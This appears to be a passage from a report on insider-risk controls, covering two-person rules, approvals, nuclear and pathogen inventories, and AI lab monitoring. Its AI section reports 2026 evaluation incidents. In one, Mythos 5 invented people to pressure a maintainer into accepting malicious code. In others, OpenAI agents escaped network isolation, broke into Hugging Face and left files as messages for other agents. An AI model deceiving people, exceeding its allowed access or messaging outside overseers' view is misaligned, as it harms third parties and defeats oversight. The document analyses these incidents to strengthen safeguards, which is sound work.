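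Force can defeat even a well-designed two-person rule. At the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, two guards each knew part of the vault combination, and an employee told a gang of robbers who they were. The robbers poured a flammable liquid over the guards, got the vault open and left with three tons of gold. Hostage-takers at the Northern Bank in Belfast overcame a two-person rule in much the same way. A company can make such coercion harder by keeping the names of its approvers secret, or by drawing them from a larger group at short notice.

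### How much safer two people are than one

Suppose each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious, and a malicious employee will always attempt a wrong act. If the act requires two randomly chosen people, the chance that both are malicious is 1 in 1,000,000. Requiring two people therefore appears a thousand times safer than trusting one.

But that figure assumes an honest partner who notices everything. If honest partners miss a wrong act one time in ten, the calculation changes:

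- Both are malicious: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001
- One is malicious and the honest partner misses the act: 2 × 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0002
- Either way, a wrong act gets through: about 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

The pair is therefore only five times safer than one person alone, rather than ten, because a pair is twice as likely to include somebody malicious. About 99.5 per cent of the remaining risk comes from inattentive honest partners, and the rest from two malicious people who happen to work together.

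If *p* is the chance that each of the two people is malicious and *m* is the chance that an honest partner misses a wrong act, the chance that a wrong act gets through is 2*p*(1 − *p*)*m* + *p*².

| How often an honest partner misses a wrong act | Chance that a wrong act gets through | Compared with one person alone |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times safer |
| 1 time in 100 | 1 in 48,000 | 48 times safer |
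| 1 time in 10 | 1 in 5,000 | 5 times safer |
| Half the time | 1 in 1,000 | No safer |
| 9 times in 10 | 1 in 560 | Nearly twice as risky |

Pairing people who barely watch each other provides very little protection and adds a second person who could steal. Giving the second person no access of their own reduces the risk. If that person can only watch and veto the act, the risk in the one-in-ten case falls to about 1 in 10,000.

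Real pairs also have problems that this calculation leaves out.

**Deference.** A junior partner may notice something wrong and say nothing because the other person is a famous scientist or the boss. If partners notice 90 per cent of wrong acts but stay silent about 30 per cent of those, they stop only 63 per cent. The chance that a wrong act gets through rises to about 1 in 1,350, which is not much better than with one person alone.

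**Collusion.** A malicious insider may bribe, threaten or persuade an honest partner. If this works on 5 per cent of the partners who would otherwise stop the act, the figure becomes about 1 in 3,400. Malicious people may also find each other. In a workforce of 1,000, a malicious employee has a 63 per cent chance of at least one malicious colleague. If such people could always recognise each other and arrange to work together, the 1 in 1,000,000 chance would rise to 1 in 1,600.

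An average miss rate can hide one very careless person. Suppose nine colleagues each miss 5 per cent of wrong acts and a tenth misses 55 per cent, for an average of 10 per cent. A malicious worker who can choose a partner will choose the tenth and succeed more than half the time. Assigning partners at random prevents this and makes it harder for conspirators to pair up, so it may be the cheapest improvement available.

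The two-person rule is more likely to show a clear benefit against honest mistakes than against malice, because mistakes are far more common. If a worker makes a dangerous slip once in 100 tasks and the partner catches nine in ten, the rate of uncaught slips falls to once in 1,000 tasks, a difference an employer could measure. The partner can also help in an emergency. US Marine Corps rules for chemical munitions required two people to stay within sight of each other, partly to prevent tampering and partly so that each could watch the other for signs of poisoning.

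### How extra guards can reduce security

Adding a third person to a two-person control may not make it safer. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford and co-author of the worst-practices guide, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear sites can make them less secure. He gave three reasons. Each new guard is another potential insider. People watch less carefully when they think others are watching. Managers who feel well protected may take greater risks, which can cancel out the safety the extra guards provided.

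In April 1994, two US fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi aircraft and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman could not identify them either and relied partly on the leader's judgment. He reported seeing two aircraft, which the leader took as agreement.

The earlier calculation shows how strong this effect must be before adding a third person makes the team less safe. If three people each miss one wrong act in ten, the risk falls to about 1 in 33,000, because all the honest ones would have to miss the same act. But if having company makes each of them miss more than about 26 per cent of wrong acts, the team of three becomes less safe than the original pair. Sagan's argument is therefore a good reason to give each watcher a separate duty and to test whether they perform it. It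 is a weaker reason to go back to one person, who has nobody watching.

Airlines have had a similar argument about requiring two people in the cockpit. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The European regulator then recommended that two people be in the cockpit at all times, which was already standard in the United States and Canada. Critics replied that bringing in a cabin attendant whenever a pilot left would create more risks than it removed, because it gave more people access to the controls. Pedersen reports that in late 2016 the regulator proposed leaving the decision to each airline.

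### The dispute over American nuclear plants

The US Department of Energy has had a two-person rule at its own nuclear sites for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates privately operated sites, has been more reluctant to adopt one. *The NRC and Nuclear Terrorism* (Lyman, 2013) describes a rule that NRC staff proposed in 2011 for plants that handle material usable in weapons and for some less sensitive plants. Two qualified and authorised people would have to be present whenever anyone moved the material, sealed a container or took an inventory.

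The staff estimated that this would cost $165,000 at the three most sensitive plants and about $550,000 at eight others, including uranium enrichment plants. Operators worried about its effects. Two commissioners, Kristine Svinicki and William Magwood, questioned its value and voted to remove it from the draft regulation. They were outvoted, but in 2013 the commission decided that the staff must first analyse the rule under its "backfit" procedure, in which the NRC must generally show that a new requirement for existing plants would substantially improve protection and that the improvement justifies the cost. The commission let the staff drop the rule from the draft to avoid delaying the other changes, and the staff did so.

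Lyman, who directed nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning research group, called the decision difficult to comprehend. He argued that nobody can sensibly put a number on the benefit of preventing the theft of enough material for a bomb, and that the benefit was self-evident and the cost minimal. By his account, the NRC's objection was mainly procedural, as it wanted the same evidence that it required for other new burdens on industry. The NRC does, however, require power reactor operators to introduce a two-person, line-of-sight rule in vital areas if they learn of a credible threat to the site.

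Lyman is right that the benefit is hard to estimate, but a break-even calculation avoids much of the difficulty. If a successful theft would do $100 billion of damage, a measure costing $165,000 pays for itself if it reduces the chance of one by about 1 in 600,000. The cost estimate is more doubtful. Spread over three plants, $165,000 would not pay for many extra staff, so the estimate probably assumes that a suitable second person is usually there already. Training that person to recognise a wrong act and checking that they pay attention would add to the cost, and most of the benefit depends on these steps.

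### Watching biologists at work

Biology laboratories have resisted the two-person rule for practical reasons. Pedersen cites Army researchers who found that copying the nuclear version would be very expensive and that laboratory rooms were too small for it. They preferred video cameras or an observer who moved between rooms. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2009 that video could be better than a second person at detecting and deterring wrongdoing. It accepted that a two-person rule might help against insiders, but called it onerous, costly and dangerous for the second person, who would risk exposure to the same pathogen. The task force also thought that constant watching lowered morale by treating everyone as a suspect.

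NSABB repeatedly declined to recommend a national mandate for two-person control, preferring to let each laboratory decide. This position is reasonable for low-risk work but harder to defend for the most dangerous agents, because a laboratory that dislikes the rule can choose not to adopt it. Pedersen found documents suggesting that Fort Detrick had some form of two-person control while Bruce Ivins worked there. If so, the laboratory did not apply it strictly enough to prevent his long evenings alone in the containment suite.

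A partner can also intervene, whereas a camera only helps people find out later what happened, unless somebody is watching live and can step in.

### Permission before an experiment begins

Biology relies more on advance approval. In the United States, an institution that receives NIH funding for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material must have an institutional biosafety committee. NIH guidelines require at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the surrounding community. Members may not take part in decisions on their own projects.

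The committee considers which organism the researchers will use, which genes they will add, what containment the work needs and whether staff have the right training. Some low-risk experiments can start as soon as the researcher has notified the committee. Riskier ones must wait for its approval, and a few also need NIH's permission.

The select-agent rules also require federal permission for two main kinds of experiment. The first makes an agent resistant to a drug, when the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control. The second creates genetic material for making certain extremely lethal toxins.

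Approval in advance works only if the researcher asks for it, because a committee that relies on submitted forms cannot stop an experiment nobody has described to it. In the 2000s a laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison made antibiotic-resistant strains of *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects cattle and people, without the required federal permission. The government fined the university $40,000.

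Researchers and officials can also disagree about who needs to be asked. In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the Covid virus. The hybrid virus killed 80 per cent of the mice infected with it, while the early strain killed 100 per cent. The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work. The NIH institute that had funded some of the underlying tools said it should have been told. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and had no duty to inform the institute.

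In May 2024 the White House published a policy that would have required the institution, and then the funding agency, to review the riskiest federally funded pathogen research. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and to pause federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order covers work that could have significant consequences for society and that makes a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or better able to resist treatment, among other outcomes. Researchers who break the new rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order gave officials 120 days to produce the new policy, but they missed that deadline in September 2025.

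A pause is a crude substitute for case-by-case approval. It stops useful projects that fit a broad definition along with the dangerous ones, and it gives institutions no settled procedure to build on. The definition is also hard for any committee to apply, because scientists often do an experiment to find out what it will produce. Reviewers can handle this by approving the work in steps and requiring researchers to stop and report if a pathogen becomes more dangerous than expected.

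### Approving an AI test with the safeguards off

AI evaluators face the same uncertainty. In the summer of 2026, two organisations ran tests of hacking ability in which AI agents attacked real targets. In both cases, people had made choices beforehand that gave the agents the opportunity to do so.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, with 19 such actions in total, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor,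 a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, and none had broken out of its test environment. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both choices were common in the field. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

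| Choice about the set-up | Why AISI made it, or what went wrong | A question for a second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet access | The agents needed to download tools, and a human attacker would have access | Which sites does this task need? |
| Developers' filters off | To measure the models' full abilities | What will block a harmful act instead? |
| No explicit limits on what agents could do online | Such limits had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training | What must the agent not do? |
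| Some task instructions set up wrongly | The agent believed that it could not succeed within the rules | Has anybody solved the task by the permitted route? |
| General security monitoring only | Nobody had built monitoring to watch this test as it ran | Who would notice a problem, and how soon? |

Such questions are easy to write afterwards. A second evaluator from the same team might well have approved the test, since the settings were normal and everyone was used to them. Someone from the security team would have been a better choice, with less interest in the result and more practice in imagining misuse. It would also have helped if permission for open internet access had expired with each new generation of models, because someone would then have had to argue for it again.

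AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time, rather than treating it as the default. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and worked on how staff make decisions about risk. It also reports that AISI was able to resume most testing that week.

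As a trusted partner, AISI can switch off the developers' filters. This standing permission involves two organisations, but it is not a two-person rule unless somebody at the developer also examines each test.

Anthropic's own October assessment concentrated on its model. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the company called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" and found that Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. The two accounts are compatible, because the model behaved badly and the set-up let it reach people outside. But the people approving a test can control only the set-up on the day, and they run the test because they don't yet know how the model will behave. AISI (2026) likewise concluded in its October analysis that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models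 behave as expected.

#### When a closed network is not closed

In OpenAI's incident, the company had meant to isolate its agents from the internet. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could test their full hacking abilities. They got round the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

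According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the agents reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. They also wrote files there as messages to other agents that were supposed to be separate from them. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

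A reviewer who read "no internet access" on an approval form would have had no reason to object to this test. Approval should therefore depend on a check of the real system, ideally by people who have tried to get out of it. The railway company made a similar mistake in 1855, when its rules required the two keys to be kept apart but one of them was in an unlocked cupboard.

In November 2026, Australia's government published *Securing AI testing environments*, mainly for senior leaders who authorise tests of AI hacking skills, including tests with safeguards reduced or disabled. It recommends that they have staff issue credentials that expire quickly, rehearse an emergency shutdown and work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards.

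A good approval procedure for the riskiest tests could be quite short. The evaluator would propose the test, and a security specialist from another team would check the actual configuration. Both would sign a record stating which filters are off, what the agent can reach, who can stop it and when the permission ends. Both would have to sign again for any later change, such as opening another network connection. For routine tests in a sealed environment, one signature and occasional spot checks would probably be enough, because people who have to approve every test soon stop reading the requests.

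### OpenAI's review between stages

OpenAI responded to the July incident by requiring a model to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage of development or use. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, lists the stages as research, internal deployment (use by staff in their ordinary work) and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that the review covers both the model and its safeguards.

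| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Checks before it enters this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A sealed environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring | See below |
| Staff use | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | The model's own training, filters and monitoring | Tests of whether it respects limits and whether staff can monitor it; the same filters against hacking and biological misuse as in the public version |
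| Release | Customers and whatever they connect | The model's own training, filters and later investigation of misuse | More safety tests; for the most capable models, tests by outsiders; a review of alerts from the period of staff use |

The step from research to staff use is the most important addition, because many people associate safety review with public release. A model with access to OpenAI's source code and internal systems can do serious damage before any customer sees it. OpenAI describes the move to staff use as a major change in risk.

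The review does not cover training, which is when a model develops its dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework. The requirement would bring AI closer to the biologists' practice of seeking approval before an experiment.

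#### Who can refuse

A review works like a second key only if the reviewers can refuse approval. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The group therefore has no veto, and its members work for the leaders they advise. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was preparing a new version. As 日本時事新聞 describes them, the November arrangements allow the group to examine decisions at each stage but do not require it to.

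The board committee may have more power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. If so, two separate bodies must agree to a release. Outsiders could judge how well this works if OpenAI published how often the committee had refused or delayed a model and why. A committee that never refuses may be receiving excellent proposals, or it may be reviewing them inattentively, like the partner in the earlier calculation.

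#### Deciding to stop

People also need to decide quickly when something goes wrong. On 20 September 2026 an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got round the internet block and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

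The company has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This doesn't shorten the time people take to give the order, but a rule that stops the model by default does. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported OpenAI's August announcement that it would halt any flagged process that its safety and research teams could not confirm as a false alarm within 30 minutes. The September run lasted much longer than that, so the rule may not yet have covered it. Under such a rule, the company loses some computing time when a reviewer is absent, busy or hesitant, but the agent doesn't keep running until somebody is sure enough to object.

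## Inventories, logs and monitoring of staff activity

Approvals cover only the actions that staff ask to take. To detect other actions, employers keep records of what they hold, who handled it and what left the site. Stealing plutonium causes a shortfall in the stock, which employers can detect if their measurements are good enough. Stealing a pathogen removes almost nothing from the stock and copying an AI model removes nothing, so the records for these have to cover people's actions.

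### Balancing the books in a plutonium plant

Material accounting in a nuclear plant resembles a shop's stocktaking. Staff take the measured stock at the start of a period, add what came in and subtract what went out. The result is the book inventory, the amount that should be on site. Then they measure what is there. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock

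If a plant opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, its books show 600 kg. If staff find only 570 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 30 kg.

An inventory gap can have innocent causes, such as powder stuck in cracks in the equipment, scrap that is hard to measure and incompetent operators (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014, *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*). But nobody can rule out theft until somebody finds the cause.

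Material is easier to account for when it comes in countable pieces, such as a power reactor's fuel assemblies. Under IAEA procedures, inspectors can leave a running reactor's core out of a yearly check if it has stayed under seal since the last check.

Keeping an accurate inventory is much harder at plants that process powders and liquids. Kuperman and colleagues quote an example from Shirley Johnson, who led the IAEA's safeguards project for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan. A plant of that size would handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1 per cent would leave an uncertainty of 80 kg. That is enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's figure of 8 kg per bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the 8 kg figure is about eight times too high.

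Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg, and the plant raises an alarm if the yearly MUF exceeds 132 kg. That threshold produces a false alarm in 5 per cent of years without a theft.

| Plutonium stolen during the year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

At the Rokkasho nuclear plant, stealing enough material for one bomb would barely change the chance that annual stocktaking raises an alarm. The IAEA's expert advisers recommend a detection probability of at least 90 to 95 per cent, with false alarms below 5 per cent. In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT calculated that annual stocktaking at Rokkasho could meet this standard only for losses of 246 kg or more. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, notes that the IAEA for a time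 adopted a more relaxed goal, based on what its measurements could achieve.

Lyman wanted the agency to accept more false alarms in return for better detection, as travellers do at airports. Nine years later, he warned in his paper with Kuperman and Sokolow that frequent false alarms may lead operators to ignore the system or switch it off. The trade would also be a bad one in this example. To have a 50 per cent chance of detecting an 8 kg theft, the plant would have to lower its threshold to 8 kg, which would cause a false alarm in 46 per cent of years without a theft.

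Balancing the accounts more often helps more, because less material passes through in each period. The same plant handles about 154 kg a week, and 1 per cent of that is 1.5 kg, so a sudden loss of 8 kg would stand out. But a full stocktaking of a large plant takes about a week. Near-real-time accounting aims to avoid this by estimating what is in the pipes and tanks while the plant runs. One such system at Rokkasho had an error of 6 per cent.

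The Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England supposedly had such accounting. In 2001 its operator and the European inspectors called the accounting system "fully operational". In 2005 the company disclosed that a pipe had leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The first sign of trouble came from the accounts rather than the plant's safety detectors, several of which were not working, but it came eight months after the leak began. Nobody had stolen any plutonium, but a thief would have needed far less than 190 kg.

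Tracing a gap in an inventory can also be slow and expensive, even when the cause is innocent. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg by 1994. The operator spent $100 million removing and replacing contaminated equipment, and took more than two years to bring the figure below 10 kg.

Plants therefore add other checks. A seal on a tank shows whether anyone has opened the tank since the last measurement. IAEA inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. Cameras record movements, such as the transfer of spent fuel from its storage pool. Portal monitors at the exits check people and vehicles for radiation and can raise an alarm while the material is still on site. These checks can't replace the accounts, because a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for seals and cameras to cover. Researchers have also defeated every type of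 seal they tested.

The IAEA designed its safeguards to catch governments that divert nuclear material, and it has no formal authority over theft by staff. Operators can use the same measurements to detect theft by staff, but with the same limits. Leonid Smirnov removed uranium from the Podolsk plant a little at a time, and the police caught him before the plant's material accounts showed the loss.

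### Why counting vials gives false comfort

Counting vials does little to reveal the theft of a pathogen, because pathogens grow. The National Research Council pointed out that a single microorganism is enough to start a new culture, which can reach a large volume within hours or a day. A thief could therefore take a tiny sample and leave the number of vials in the freezer unchanged. Portal monitors don't help either, because no detector available at the time of the council's report could sense a pathogen at a distance.

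The anthrax flask RMR-1029 is an example of how hard it is for an inventory to reveal a small removal. Rockwood (2011), in *The Anthrax Files*, describes a receipt from October 1997 that made Bruce Ivins the custodian of the 1,000-millilitre flask. Gordon and Engelberg (2011), in *Secret Reports*, obtained two previously undisclosed security reviews of his laboratory, both completed in 2002, and reported that a few drops of anthrax would have been enough to grow the spores for the letters. Three drops are about 0.15 millilitres, or one part in 6,700 of a full flask, and no record of the volume could show a loss that small. The review team from Sandia concluded that even perfect procedures would have offered little way to detect a removal from a flask.

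The laboratory had no rules for moving specimens between buildings, and a test tube of Ivins's spores stood for weeks in a refrigerator in a second building. Its personnel database omitted 213 employees and still listed 80 who had left. According to an FBI (2006) file, staff could not identify the flask with certainty, partly because the buildings held so much glassware. The door records were more useful to investigators because they showed who had entered the containment suite and when, though they did not record what anyone did inside.

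Under the select-agent rules as they stood in 2009, a laboratory had to record the strain and source of each agent in long-term storage, where it was, who took it out and returned it, and why. For toxins, which do not reproduce, it also had to record the current quantity. Laboratories had to protect these records from alteration, and approved staff had to report any sign that someone had tampered with them.

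The National Research Council wanted the government to stop requiring counts of vials, except when material moves between laboratories, because the counts create a false sense of security. It preferred records of which agents a laboratory has, where they are, and who has access to them, when, and for what purpose. These records would cover cultures in use and infected animals as well as frozen stocks.

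Inventories of pathogens are still worth keeping because emergency crews can use them to learn what is in a building, and laboratories can use them to find forgotten stock. In July 2014, scientists at the NIH campus near Washington found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room. The National Science and Technology Council (2015) describes a later federal effort that urged departments to set up lasting inventory control systems.

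### A copy leaves the original in place

Model weights are harder still to account for. Since a theft leaves the file unchanged, the company has to notice the copying itself.

| | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Pathogen | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief must take | Kilograms | A trace | Most or all of a very large file |
| Effect on the stock | It falls by the amount taken | Too small to measure | None |
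| What a check at the exit can look for | Radiation | Almost nothing | Large data transfers and storage devices |
| Most useful record | Measured balances, backed by seals | Who had access, when and why | Who read the files and how much data left |

The large size of the weights helps the defender, and RAND's limits on outgoing data rely on it. A company can also keep a similar material balance for data by adding up everything that leaves the servers holding the weights, subtracting the answers, charts and backups it can explain, and investigating the rest. The plutonium example suggests that this works best where little passes through. An extra gigabyte is easy to notice if the servers send out only short answers, but if they also carry ordinary office traffic, the unexplained remainder will be too large every day to be informative.

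A company also needs records of what each person does so that it can detect the theft of a short research idea or misuse that involves no copying.

### What an AI company can record

A company controls the computers its staff work on, so it can record a great deal:

- **Queries to internal models:** who asked, which version answered, the full exchange, and which filters were on.
- **Fine-tuning:** who started the run, what data they used and where the new version went.
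- **Weights:** which accounts and programs read the files, and how much data left the server afterwards.
- **Controls:** every change to permissions, to filters and to the logging itself.

Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators whether they log all use of their internal models and whether they search the logs for unusual patterns. They also ask about rate limits, which cap how much a person can request in a given time, and about tools that stop sensitive data from leaving the developer's systems. They recommend putting these details in a confidential annex because a malicious insider could learn from them.

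Software can search the logs in two main ways. A fixed rule raises an alert when a specified event occurs, such as a copy of the weights appearing outside the approved servers. Fixed rules suit acts that are almost never legitimate. Anomaly detection compares a person's activity with their own past activity or with that of colleagues in the same job, and flags large differences. It can detect activity that nobody thought to write a rule for, but it also flags people who have changed projects or are working late to meet a deadline.

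Dangerous-capability evaluators are hard to monitor because their job is to ask for help with weapons and cyberattacks. In Anthropic's review of its contractor platforms, nearly all the transcripts flagged as high risk came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming. Checking who had written a transcript and why therefore ruled out far more alerts than reading it did. This is efficient, but it assumes that people with a legitimate reason to ask dangerous questions don't also intend harm. Reading a random sample of their transcripts as well is a sensible precaution.

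For alerts about current staff, a reasonable procedure would be as follows.

1. Software groups duplicate alerts and ranks them by the harm that the act could do.
2. An analyst outside the person's team looks for an ordinary explanation, such as an approved test.
3. If there is none, the analyst asks the person or their manager. If asking could endanger an investigation, the case goes to a small group from security, legal and personnel.
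4. Where the possible harm is severe and hard to undo, the company suspends the relevant access while this goes on.

An analyst who reviews staff queries should be able to see the approval records for dangerous tests. A query that matches a signed test plan is probably routine, but the same query made a week after the approval expired warrants a call to the person who made it. This does not settle how much monitoring staff should have to accept.

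### How often monitoring is right

Detection rates are hard to measure because a company rarely knows how many real insiders it has. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by planting fake ones.

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Ted Senator, Henry Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes one of the more realistic trials. It used the records of about 5,500 people at a company, who together performed about 5.5 million actions a day. An independent team inserted simulated malicious behaviour into the data, and software then ranked each person's activity on each day by how suspicious it looked. At its best, the software ranked a day containing simulated behaviour above a randomly chosen ordinary day 97.9 per cent of the time. Its list of the 50 most suspicious days contained up to 65 times as many days with simulated behaviour as a random list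 would.

That is impressive, but its value depends on how rare malicious activity is. If one day's activity in 10,000 were malicious, a list of 50 entries with 65 times as many malicious entries as chance would produce would still contain only about 0.3 of them, so an analyst would work through about three such lists, on average, to find one.

Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams*, tested neural networks on artificial records made for this kind of research. Their best model gave malicious events an average suspicion score higher than the scores of about 95.5 per cent of all activity. An analyst would still have to review roughly the most suspicious twentieth of all activity to reach a typical malicious event. Both trials also used invented attacks, so they are weak evidence of how well such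 tools would detect an insider who behaves in a way the inventors did not imagine.

Even a low rate of false alarms can produce a lot of work. If a company monitors 2,000 staff and each has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm on a working day, analysts get about 20 false alarms a day. At half an hour each, these take ten hours to review. Cutting the rate to 0.1 per cent reduces the work to an hour a day, but usually means missing more real cases. AI reviewers have made it practical to check more activity, because they can read far more than people can, but companies still need to know how often these reviewers are wrong.

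Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report what fraction of known bad behaviour by AI models their AI-based monitors catch, and how often those monitors raise false alarms. For human insiders, they ask only how monitoring works and whether it includes anomaly detection, though they also recommend penetration tests that imitate insiders. Developers could use such tests to estimate both rates for staff monitoring. A few trusted people would carry out harmless imitations of theft or misuse without warning the analysts, and the company would count how many the analysts noticed.

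### Where the record fails

A log is weak evidence against anyone who can edit it. System administrators often can, since they maintain the machines that store it. The usual remedy is to send each entry immediately to a separate system that those administrators cannot change. Each entry can also include a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that if someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. Nuclear inspectors have a similar concern at Rokkasho, where the IAEA shares an analytical laboratory with the plant's operator. Kuperman and colleagues warn that sharing the laboratory creates an opportunity for tampering.

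Judging by the cases at AI companies, missing logs are a more common problem than falsified ones. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, one flag turned off both the blocking and the logging. A company can guard against this by setting an alert for when a system that normally produces thousands of log entries an hour produces none, and having someone find out why.

Records are also of little use if nobody looks at them in time. The National Research Council found that live video monitoring of laboratories is expensive because it needs staff trained to recognise wrongdoing. It cited a report that laboratories kept recordings for between a few weeks and a year, so the footage might no longer exist when investigators wanted it. In OpenAI's September incident, the monitoring worked and a person responded within minutes, but the run continued for more than two hours. A company should therefore measure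 how long an act continues before it stops, as well as how long the alert takes.

When an AI agent works under an employee's login, its actions are logged in the employee's name, so the log may not show which of them acted. The employee could be blamed for the agent's mistake, or could blame the agent for something they did deliberately. When an agent on Anthropic's cluster deleted a large number of jobs, the company could not confirm what the agent had been trying to do. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to its task and to the person who started it, and any agents it starts should carry the same link.

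AI agents also make it harder to tell which activity is unusual. An employee with twenty agents can open more files in a morning than a person could read in a month. Alert thresholds based on human speed would be triggered all day, but if the company raises them to reduce false alarms, it may miss a real theft. Separate baselines for people and agents would help, as would narrower permissions, since an agent that can read only one project's files cannot do much outside that project.

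Finally, some insiders know the thresholds, either because they work in security or because they have seen which acts get a response. Robert Hanssen could check whether the FBI was investigating him. Companies can restrict who knows the thresholds and who can open investigators' files, but secrecy alone is weak protection because the people who set the thresholds are insiders too. Random checks are better because nobody can know in advance which day or whose work they will cover. Kuperman and colleagues report that the International Panel on Fissile Materials recommended short-notice random inspections for commercial nuclear plants. A hard limit on outgoing data also works against someone who knows exactly what the limit is.

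## Conflicts of interest and independent auditors

People who interpret log alerts, or decide whether a test result is bad enough to delay a release, may have a conflict of interest, meaning a stake such as shares, pay, career or friendship that could bias the decision. There are four main remedies. They can disclose the stake, step aside from the decision (recusal) or give up the stake (divestment), or their employer or the government can give the decision to a separate organisation (structural separation).

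### How a stake biases an honest person

In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same file on a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One student played the injured rider and the other the defendant, and both could earn a bonus for accurately predicting what a judge had awarded. Students playing the rider predicted considerably higher awards than those playing the defendant. Among pairs who knew their roles before reading the file, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of pairs who learned their roles afterwards. Because the bonus rewarded accuracy, the stake seems to have changed how the students read the evidence.

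Bias can enter a safety assessment at many points. Suppose a reviewer estimates the risk from a model by multiplying the chances that somebody tries to misuse it, that it gives real help, that the filters fail and that nobody notices in time. If each of the four estimates is 20 per cent too low, the result is 41 per cent of the true figure (0.8⁴), even though no single estimate looks unreasonable.

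Reviewers may also examine unfavourable results more closely than favourable ones. If a test correctly flags a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time, the model has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck. If evaluators suspect a fault whenever the model fails, and rerun the test once, that chance rises to 19 per cent. Each rerun may be a sensible precaution, but rerunning only the tests that the model fails biases the results in its favour.

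### What each remedy can and cannot do

Disclosure is the simplest remedy and keeps experts with conflicts of interest available, but it doesn't remove their stake and can make their advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of the coins in a jar. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were high suggested about $20 on average if their stake was secret, and about $24 if it was disclosed. The guessers trusted the advisers less after disclosure, but not by enough to offset the higher suggestions. Disclosure is more useful to a regulator or rival expert who can check the work than to a reader who can only guess how much to discount it.

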